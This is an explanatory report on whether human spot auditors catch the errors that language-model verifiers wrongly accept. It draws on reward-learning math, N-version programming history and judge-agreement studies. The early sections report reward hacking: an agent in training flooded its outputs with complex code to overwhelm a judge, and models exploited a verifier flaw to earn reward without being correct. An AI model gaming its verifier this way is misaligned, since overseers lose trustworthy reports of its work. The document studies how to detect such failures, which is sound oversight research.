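# Whether human spot auditors catch errors that model verifiers miss

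## What is a spot audit supposed to add to a model verifier?

Language models write answers, proofs and computer programs faster than people can read them, so developers leave much of the checking to software. A *model verifier* is a language model, or a system built on one, that decides whether an output is correct or good. Researchers usually call it a model judge when it scores or compares answers. In a *spot audit*, people check by hand a sample of the outputs that the verifier has already judged, and use the result to decide how far to trust it on the rest. The audit adds something only if people catch errors that the verifier misses, and the usual way of reporting an audit doesn't show whether they do.

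### How a verdict becomes a reward

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a very simple model verifier. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives a question, the reference answer and another model's answer, and replies YES or NO. It does not see the reasoning behind the answer. For other tasks, the study uses ordinary programs, one to test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent and another to run generated code against test cases. The verdicts are used as the reward during training and to measure how often a finished model is right.

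Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and strengthening whatever earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier error, set out the common recipe. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt,

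advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become likelier. Say that out of eight attempts two are right and pass, one is wrong and passes, and five fail. The mean is 3/8, so each attempt that passed has an advantage of about +1.29 and each that failed about −0.77. The wrong answer that passed gets exactly as hard a push as the right ones.

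That wrong answer is a *false accept*, a wrong output that the verifier passes as correct. Many papers call it a false positive. The opposite error, a false reject, deprives the model of a good example, while a false accept gives it a bad example that the reward doesn't mark as bad. If the model learns to produce the flaw reliably, the result is a *reward hack*, an output that earns a high automated score without doing the intended task. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case in which an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the model judge and led to false accepts.

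A verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and exploit it repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi report one run in which experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly passed answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

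### Why the training logs are not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, proves that developers cannot in general find such errors in the verifier's own records. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, one where every output it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. Training responds only to the verdicts, so it runs identically in both worlds and leaves identical logs. A monitor that reads only the logs must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, and more logging does not help. Someone who knows the task may be able to rule out one of the worlds, using knowledge that is not in the logs.

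In their experiment, a small language model had to rewrite a string of digits by given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. When training also used audits of every accepted answer, the share of correct answers rose to 97.2%. It was 95.2% when only a quarter of the accepted answers were audited.

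So a spot audit supplies information that the verifier cannot, provided the audit reveals the truth. Moya and colleagues assume that it does, and they note that their argument does not cover audits with systematic errors. But a human auditor is also fallible. If the auditor accepts every wrong output that the verifier accepts, the audit does not help distinguish the two worlds, and the auditor has the same problem as the verifier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about human oversight generally. Error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and whether the overseer can identify them, and badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

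### The conditional catch rate

Only wrong outputs matter for this question, and they fall into four cells, depending on whether the verifier catches them and whether the human does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the verifier passes 10 of those 100. Suppose also that a human auditor, shown all 100, would catch 80. In the table, the first figure in each cell assumes that the verifier and the human err independently, and the figure in brackets shows one way their errors might overlap.

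| 100 wrong outputs | Human catches | Human misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier catches | 72 (77) | 18 (13) | 90 |
| Verifier misses | 8 (3) | 2 (7) | 10 |
| Total | 80 (80) | 20 (20) | 100 |

The auditor's overall catch rate is 80% either way. What a developer needs to know is the *conditional catch rate*, the share of the verifier's false accepts that a human auditor rejects when shown them:

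P(human rejects | output wrong, verifier accepts).

It depends only on the second row. If errors are independent, the human is just as likely to catch an error the verifier missed as any other, so the conditional rate is also 80% and the auditor catches 8 of the 10. If the two checkers have *correlated errors*, meaning they err on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict, the auditor may catch only 3. The conditional rate is then 30%, and 7 errors get past both checkers instead of 2.

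We can't tell from the 80% figure which case is true. The auditor misses 20 wrong outputs, which could include all of the 10 that the verifier misses or none of them, so the conditional catch rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Overlap is plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a model's wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself, and a person who shares the misconception will presumably do the same.

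The conditional catch rate means little without the share of correct outputs that the same auditor wrongly rejects, because an auditor who rejects everything has a conditional catch rate of 100% but is useless.

### Agreement is a different quantity

Audits commonly report agreement instead, meaning the share of sampled verdicts on which the human and the verifier agree. They often add Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In the worked example, high agreement is, if anything, evidence against independent confirmation, even though it looks like confirmation.

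With both error rates held fixed, the auditor and the verifier agree more often as the audit becomes less useful. If neither ever rejects a correct output, and the auditor catches *c* of the verifier's 10 false accepts, then the auditor also catches 80 − *c* of the 90 errors that the verifier caught. That leaves 10 + *c* errors that only the verifier caught, so the two disagree on 10 + 2*c* of the 1,000 outputs. They agree 97.4% of the time if their errors are independent (*c* = 8), 98.4% if the auditor catches only 3 false accepts, and 99% if the auditor catches none.

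Low agreement with human labels, by contrast, can disqualify a verifier. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents comply with policies, the human annotators disagreed with one another on only one instance, but the model judge's agreement with their 207 consensus labels was near chance. For one critical policy, the annotators upheld none of the violations the judge had flagged. The annotators plainly did not share the judge's errors, and the audit exposed those errors.

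A human auditor and a model verifier can agree because both are right or because both miss the same errors. For *D3-Gym* (2026), a set of scientific programming tasks, one author labelled 52 outputs and matched the model judge on 48. In all four disagreements, the judge rejected an output that the author accepted, so the judge has perfect precision when measured against the author's labels. The paper infers that the judge does not let low-quality outputs through. But the judge would also have perfect precision if the author had missed every flaw that the judge missed.

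A sample may also happen to contain no false accepts. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with it on 48; both disagreements were false rejects. The team then checked every finding the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one false accept. People can also catch false accepts when overall agreement is high, as in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where judges matched people about as well as people matched each other.

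### The Brain Researcher audit

A fairly careful audit shows how much we can learn from agreement between human auditors and model verifiers. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents analyse brain-imaging data. For part of the evaluation, three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether the source an agent cited supported its claim. To validate the automated scoring, the team drew a random 20% of the scored results, 272 in total, and checked each by hand against its recorded verdict. They confirmed 261 verdicts, or 96%, with a kappa of 0.94. All 11 discrepancies were among the 245 judgements about citations, and each differed by one step in severity.

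The sample was random, and the team published the item-by-item sheet. The result makes it unlikely that the judges often erred in ways a human reader would notice. The audit cannot show how many bad citations both the judges and the human reader accepted as good, because every such case counts among the 261 confirmations.

The direction of the discrepancies is also weaker evidence than it seems for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the judges erred on the strict side and that the platform's measured gains are therefore conservative. In nine of the 11 cases, the judge called a source unrelated where the human saw partial support, but the benchmark gives no credit for either. In a tenth, the judge and the human chose different labels for non-support. Only the remaining case affects credit, and it is a false accept under the benchmark's rule, because the judge found full support where the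 human found partial support. The audit can't show how many false accepts there were in total.

In *blind review*, the auditor records a judgement before seeing the automated one. Checking against the recorded verdict instead leaves room for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated verdict with less checking than it deserves.

In the same project, a human reviewer did catch an error that the automated review had passed. In a study of brain connectivity in schizophrenia, an agent tested a hypothesis under 480 combinations of analytic choices and counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the effect ran in the wrong direction. The reviewer found the error by inspecting the code, the output files and the plotted results. The correction reduced the apparent support from nearly universal to 12 of 24 distinct comparisons. People do sometimes catch errors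 that verifiers miss, but this case can't be used to calculate how often, because nobody knows how many errors got past both the automated review and the reviewer.

### Why the measurement needs a third source

Counting the errors that both checkers miss requires *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict on each output from a source other than the checkers being compared. Researchers can then select the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, mix them with correct ones, give them to auditors who do not know which are which, and count the rejections.

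Some tasks come with an exact check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses policies written as executable code, so a program can determine whether a model's explanation of a policy decision is right. The study trains models against deliberately degraded verifiers while the exact one scores every output, which shows the gap between reward and truth at each step. For other tasks, researchers can plant the errors themselves. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, propose slipping wrong labels into an annotator's work to see whether the annotator objects. For comparing several model judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes the judges share.

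These standards have weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues tested their automated review on a library of 60 cases, 16 of them invalid, and it accepted none of the 16. With so few invalid cases, the true rate of false accepts could still be as high as 19%, and the team had assembled the library after the schizophrenia error prompted a new check. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses a stricter verifier as its standard and acknowledges that this is a proxy for correctness, not proof. Sometimes better ground truth simply requires more human work. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), annotators discussed three translations into formal logic on which they had disagreed, and for two of them they rejected a strict first reading that the model judges had shared. If the annotators had kept that reading, the error would have been recorded as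 agreement between them and the model judges.

A conditional catch rate measured this way describes one auditor, one verifier and one way of working, and it may change if the way of working does. Three review formats are meant to give the auditor a view of the output that the verifier may have lacked. In *execution-assisted review*, the person reads the code, runs it and inspects its behaviour. In *adversarial review*, a person or a model is assigned to find fault with the output, or two sides argue over it. In *domain-expert review*, a specialist checks the output against knowledge of the field that a general reader lacks.

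## Why do independent checkers make the same mistakes?

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they never communicate. Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs safer with *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs every version on each input, and the system acts on the answer that most versions give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles proposed the method in the 1970s, and Airbus later used separately written software in the flight controls of the A320.

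If three versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails on only about three inputs in a million. If the versions always fail together, the vote still fails on one input in 1,000, and the extra versions are a waste of money. The same calculation applies to checkers of AI outputs, with false accepts in place of program failures.

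### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same six-page specification. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and counted a failure whenever a program's output differed from that of a reference program.

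To find out what independence would predict, take the share of inputs on which each version failed, p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the program versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine the probability P₀ that none fails on a given input and the probability P₁ that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, two or more versions would then fail together about 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) times. The actual number was so much larger that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

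The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, used the published data to calculate how much a second version helped. The average version failed on 702 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, pairs with one version from each university would have failed together on an average of 0.36 inputs in a million, but they failed together on 10.9. This is 30 times as often as independence predicts, but only about 1/64 as often as the average single version failed.

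The experiment showed that multiplying error rates does not correctly predict the benefit of a second version. Popov and colleagues point out that it did not prove N-version programming useless, although people who remember only the first ratio often say it did. Across all possible three-version systems built from the 27 programs, the average system was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, but some systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

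### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, did not accept that the experiment counted against their method. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Several objections concern quality. The critics called the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests far too few, and noted that the programmers were students on a course. Knight and Leveson reply that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the 200 cases only screened out versions unfit for the experiment. The students' programs also failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA programmers were students too, although in the latest experiment they were paid and worked in pairs over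 a summer.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow different solutions. UCLA's own later experiment had a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answer that their specification was short because they deliberately left out advice on how to solve the problem, while UCLA's prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. They seem to be right, since prescribing these details makes the programs more alike.

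The claim that UCLA had obtained different results depends on counting identical faults rather than coincident failures, in which programs fail on the same input. Avizienis and Lyu reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting their programs. But different faults can also cause coincident failures, and the UCLA papers did not test whether failures were statistically independent. Knight and Leveson found coincident failures that came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 programs from another experiment, likewise found that conceptually unrelated errors can cause coincident failures.

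The best evidence against the critics is an experiment led by NASA, with Kelly on the team. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions by a method close to UCLA's, and the team also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. None of this settles how professional teams would fare on large systems, and Knight and Leveson say their result holds for one application. But they mention that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none, at universities 3,000 miles apart, made faults that caused failures on the same inputs.

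### Some errors are harder to catch than others

Working separately evidently does not make failures independent. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why, using only the fact that some inputs are harder than others. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets out the argument for programs, and the same argument applies to checkers.

Let x be a wrong output, and let θ(x) be the probability that a checker picked at random from some population, such as all trained code reviewers, misses it. Suppose that two such checkers work entirely separately. On any particular x, they both miss with probability θ(x)². To get the probability that both miss a randomly chosen wrong output, we take the average over all of them, E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty varies from one wrong output to another, and by definition

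Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Rearranging gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two error rates. The variance is added to this product and is zero only if every wrong output is equally hard to catch. So two checkers from the same population will, on average, miss more errors together than independence predicts, even if they never communicate. If the first checker misses an error, that error is more likely to be a hard one, so the second checker is more likely to miss it too. This matters for spot audits because the verifier's false accepts are selected in the same way, with the errors that were easy for it already removed.

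A low average error rate does not prevent checkers from making the same mistakes. The review by Littlewood and colleagues gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, so all failures occur in the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example, they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

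The result applies to the average over many possible pairs, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that the checkers don't influence each other, so it leaves out any errors that automation bias adds.

### When the checkers find different things hard

A human auditor and a model verifier do not come from the same population, so an output that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to this case in 1989. Give the verifier a difficulty function θ_A with average μ_A, and the human a difficulty function θ_B with average μ_B. If the two work separately, then

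P(both miss) = E[θ_A θ_B] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same outputs tend to be hard for both checkers, and negative if outputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two checkers together catch more errors than they would if their mistakes were independent.

Dividing by μ_A gives the share of the verifier's false accepts that the human also misses. The conditional catch rate is therefore

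1 − μ_B − Cov(θ_A, θ_B)/μ_A.

The first part, 1 − μ_B, is the human's ordinary catch rate on wrong outputs. The last term is the correction for overlap.

Suppose two checkers each find half of the wrong outputs easy and half hard, and miss 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 50% overall. The share that both miss depends on whether they find the same outputs hard.

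| Which outputs are hard for the human? | Covariance | Both miss | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones as for the verifier | +0.16 | 41% | 18% |
| Unrelated to the verifier's | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| The ones that are easy for the verifier | −0.16 | 9% | 82% |

In the top row, both checkers miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy half and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the hard half, which averages to 41%. In the bottom row, every output is easy for one checker and hard for the other, so both miss 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The human is equally skilled in all three rows but catches more than four times as many of the verifier's false accepts in the bottom row as in the top.

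Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. If a third checker struggles with the same errors as the two in the top row, the share of errors that every checker misses falls only from 41% to 36.5%. If the checkers were independent, it would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

### Reading code and testing it

Negative covariance also occurs in practice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the theory to people looking for faults in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, using data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. In that experiment, psychologists trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test what the program did. The psychologists planted eight faults in each of two programs. All the faults came from real signalling projects, and either method could detect them. The analysis covers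 27 checkers and 36 testers.

In one of the programs, the two groups had trouble with different faults. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another escaped 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would get past various pairs of people working separately:

| Pair | Faults missed, first program | Faults missed, second program |
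|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, the mixed pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently. In the first, the covariance is slightly positive, so the mixed pair does slightly worse than independence would predict, but still better than two people using the same method. The paper proves that if two methods are equally good when applied twice, applying each once is always better than applying either twice, unless exactly the same faults are hard for both. So a human auditor can be worth having even if human and model errors are positively correlated, provided the correlation is weaker than that between two models. If one method is much better than the other, though, using the better one twice may still be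 best.

The evidence is limited because the experiment used only 16 planted faults and the participants were students. The percentages for pairs are calculated from individual miss rates, since nobody worked in pairs. But the experiment suggests that the negative covariance arose because people who read code look at different evidence from people who run it. Those reading the code missed 70% of the faults involving the rules for naming a train's route along the track, while testers missed only 29%. The testers did worse on all other faults.

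### Self-checks and voting

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) compared two ways of catching faults automatically. In the study, 24 programmers added self-checks to existing versions of a program. A self-check is code that tests whether the program's intermediate results make sense as it runs. Some of these checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. Voting compares only the final outputs, so it finds a fault only when one version's output differs from the others'. A self-check can find a fault in the program's internal state even when the fault doesn't show in the final output.

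This extra view did not make self-checks dependable. Some programmers wrote much better checks than others. Some potentially useful checks missed errors because programmers put them in the wrong place, and others raised false alarms. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* reports that systems with acceptance checks, which decide whether to use a program's result or call on another version, gained more reliability than voting systems, provided the checks failed independently of the programs they were checking.

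More testing does not guarantee independence either. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who devise tests may well make the same mistakes as people who write the programs.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

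Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, which has revived interest in the question. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screen like the one in the original experiment, and 27 of those then made no mistakes on a million inputs.

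The other 21 programs did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these pairs combined programs from different agent systems, so changing supplier did not guarantee different errors.

Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, while the smallest enclosing circle is only as wide as the distance between the outer two, so a program with this mistake will report that the points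 do not fit when they do. Many of the coincident failures in the 1980s also came from geometric calculations, which suggests that some of the same things are hard for both people and models, at least in this task.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The averages make the gain look more general than it was, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting works well when only one program in a group is wrong. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, but many failed on about that number because two members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

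In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. If two solutions fail independently, one on F₁ of T tests and the other on F₂, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions to a problem shared significantly more failures than that. For edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure was 71.78%.

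This baseline treats all the tests as equally hard, so part of the excess must be the Eckhardt–Lee effect. The excess still limited the benefit of majority voting, which raised the average share of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. This was less than half the gain that independence would have allowed. Groups of three drawn from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The best pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the best single model's 0.98.

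Most of the twelve models were small or old by the standards of 2026. The stronger models' mistakes overlapped less with those of other models, though repeated attempts by one strong model still tended to fail the same tests. A more basic limitation is that both studies measure mistakes in writing programs, and neither includes human checkers. Researchers have also measured correlated errors among model judges, but those measurements don't show how the judges' errors covary with people's.

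Counting shared test failures can also understate how much two solutions have in common. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct solutions by hand. For one problem about how values are connected on a grid, 34 faulty solutions produced 16 different patterns of test failures. Yet most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignored how the values were arranged. These solutions might have failed together more often on a different set of tests.

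### When the specification is ambiguous

Shared errors can also come from the instructions. In the interceptor specification, two conditions concern the angle formed by three points, but the text doesn't say whether to measure the inside angle or the complementary outside one. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification prescribes an approximate rule for comparing numbers, and under that rule the two readings sometimes give different answers. Ron and colleagues' reference program uses the inside angle. Programs written by one of Google's models used the outside angle, and the study counted the resulting differences as failures.

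A human auditor who works from the same document also has to choose a reading. If the auditor and the model choose the same reading but the person who set the task meant a different one, the auditor will approve a wrong output. If the auditor and the model choose different readings, their disagreement may reveal the ambiguity, but it does not show which of them is right. Something similar happened with the logic translations in the previous section, where human annotators at first shared the model judges' strict reading and changed their minds only after discussion.

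An ambiguity with one tempting wrong reading makes θ(x) high for everyone who relies on the same text, so extra auditors will mostly repeat the error, however careful they are. Information from outside the text helps, such as a conversation with the person who set the task. According to the review by Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

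Precise specifications prevent the shared mistakes that come from ambiguity, but not those with other causes. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because their statements are unambiguous and allow only one correct behaviour, yet the solutions still failed together. An auditor can therefore make the same mistakes as a model either by misreading the task in the same way or by understanding it correctly but finding the same flaws hard to see.

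## Are people and model judges fooled by the same answers?

Researchers have compared model judges' errors with each other far more often than with people's errors. The comparisons between models show how much a second model adds to a first, and a human auditor has to add more than that.

### How many votes a panel is worth

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more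 accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

This measure is no use for a verifier that only accepts or rejects, since there is only one way to be wrong. For such verdicts, researchers correlate the errors themselves. If two judges err on shares *a* and *b* of the items, and both err on a share *c*, their error correlation is

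φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors overlap as much as independence predicts, and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items. When both judges have the same error rate *m*, each is right on a share (1 − φ)(1 − *m*) of the items that the other gets wrong. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the second judge is right on 90% of all items but only 45% of the first judge's errors.

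For a whole panel, the usual summary is the effective number of judges. Suppose *k* judges have similar error rates and an average error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single judge. For *n* independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

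*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli had the models reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike.

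The errors of more accurate judges can overlap even more. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula above, when one of them is wrong, another is right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

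The study also tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, as judges. They were right on only 66% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the most capable models, known as frontier models. These figures imply that an open-weight judge is right on about 57% of the pairs that a frontier judge gets wrong, and wrong on about a third of the pairs that the frontier judge gets right. Adding the five weak judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote.

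A human auditor who is less accurate than the verifier may still catch many of its errors, but someone then needs a way to decide which is right when the two disagree.

### What human labels hide

Most comparisons between people and model judges treat the human verdict as the correct one, and this determines which errors they can find. A wrong output may fool both the judge and the human reader, only the judge, or only the reader. A study that relies on human labels records them like this:

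| A wrong output that fools | Human verdict | Judge's verdict | What the study records |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | accept | accept | Both are correct |
| only the judge | reject | accept | False accept by the judge |
| only the person | accept | reject | False reject by the judge |

When a study uses human labels as the ground truth, it misses errors that fool both people and the model judge, and it records errors that fool only people as the judge's mistakes. The study records a false accept only when the judge accepts an answer that people rejected, so people's measured catch rate on the judge's false accepts is always 100%, regardless of their accuracy.

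Using more annotators removes individual slips but not mistakes that most people make. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But the annotators' majority answer is treated as correct, so if most of them misread a sentence, the models that read it correctly are marked wrong.

### Answers that fool judges but not people

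Human labels reveal many cases in which an answer fooled a model judge but not a person. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs and then judged one another's feedback. Measured against human annotation, the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting helped little. Treating feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges objected worked much better, reducing the largest error in estimates of a model's quality from 17.6% to 2.8%. This suggests that a few judges often noticed a problem but were outvoted. In other work, model judges have accepted responses with no content, which hardly any human reader would accept.

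*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, includes a blind human audit of 225 answers that the model judge had accepted and 225 that it had rejected. The auditors rejected 22 of the accepted answers, nearly 10%, and accepted nine of the rejected ones. They could see the reference answer, so they probably missed few errors, and most of the 22 are likely to be wrong answers that the judge accepted. Spot auditors usually have no reference answer when they check new work.

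In *CulturalRiddles*, native speakers and two model judges scored strong models' answers to riddles about the speakers' own cultures, and both groups had the reference answer. Of the answers that people rejected, both judges accepted 9.0% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so using both removed only some of the mistakes. They also rejected over a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the reference, where local knowledge helps most.

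In part of the study, two native speakers scored each answer. They disagreed about whether it was correct in 27% of the cases where the two model judges disagreed, but in only about 3% of the others. So people and models seem to find some of the same answers hard, and this positive covariance makes an audit less useful. But disagreement isn't the same as error, and both people and both models may agree on a wrong verdict.

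In Kohli's data, difficulty for people seems to explain only a little of the overlap among models' errors. If the nine judges had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than it was. Disagreement among the human annotators accounted for 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. Most of the models' shared errors must therefore come from something other than the ambiguities that divide people. This is encouraging for human auditors, but a sentence that nearly everyone misreads looks easy on this measure because annotators agree on it.

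Model judges that all disagree with a human label have not necessarily been fooled. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges with a different design make different errors. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took the 84 wrong ratings in which one such model, Jev, was most confident and checked how three language models had rated the same items. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50% if errors were independent. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

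But of the 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Jev and the language models also tended to give lower ratings than people, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. A judge that is too harsh rejects good answers. The study is good evidence that a new design doesn't guarantee different errors, but weaker evidence on whether people would catch bad answers that the judges pass.

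Human graders seem to have a clearer advantage on mathematics written by people. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a second grader marked 50 real student solutions without seeing the original marks. The two graders gave the same mark 82% of the time and never disagreed severely. Every model judge severely misjudged at least 26% of the solutions. But with only 50 solutions, the true rate of severe disagreement between graders could be as high as 6%. Two people who apply the same marking scheme may also overlook the same flaw.

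### Testing people and models against a known truth

Very few studies test people and models on the same wrong answers and check their judgments against a ground truth that came from neither. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale, with 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The study aimed to find out whether a model's written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

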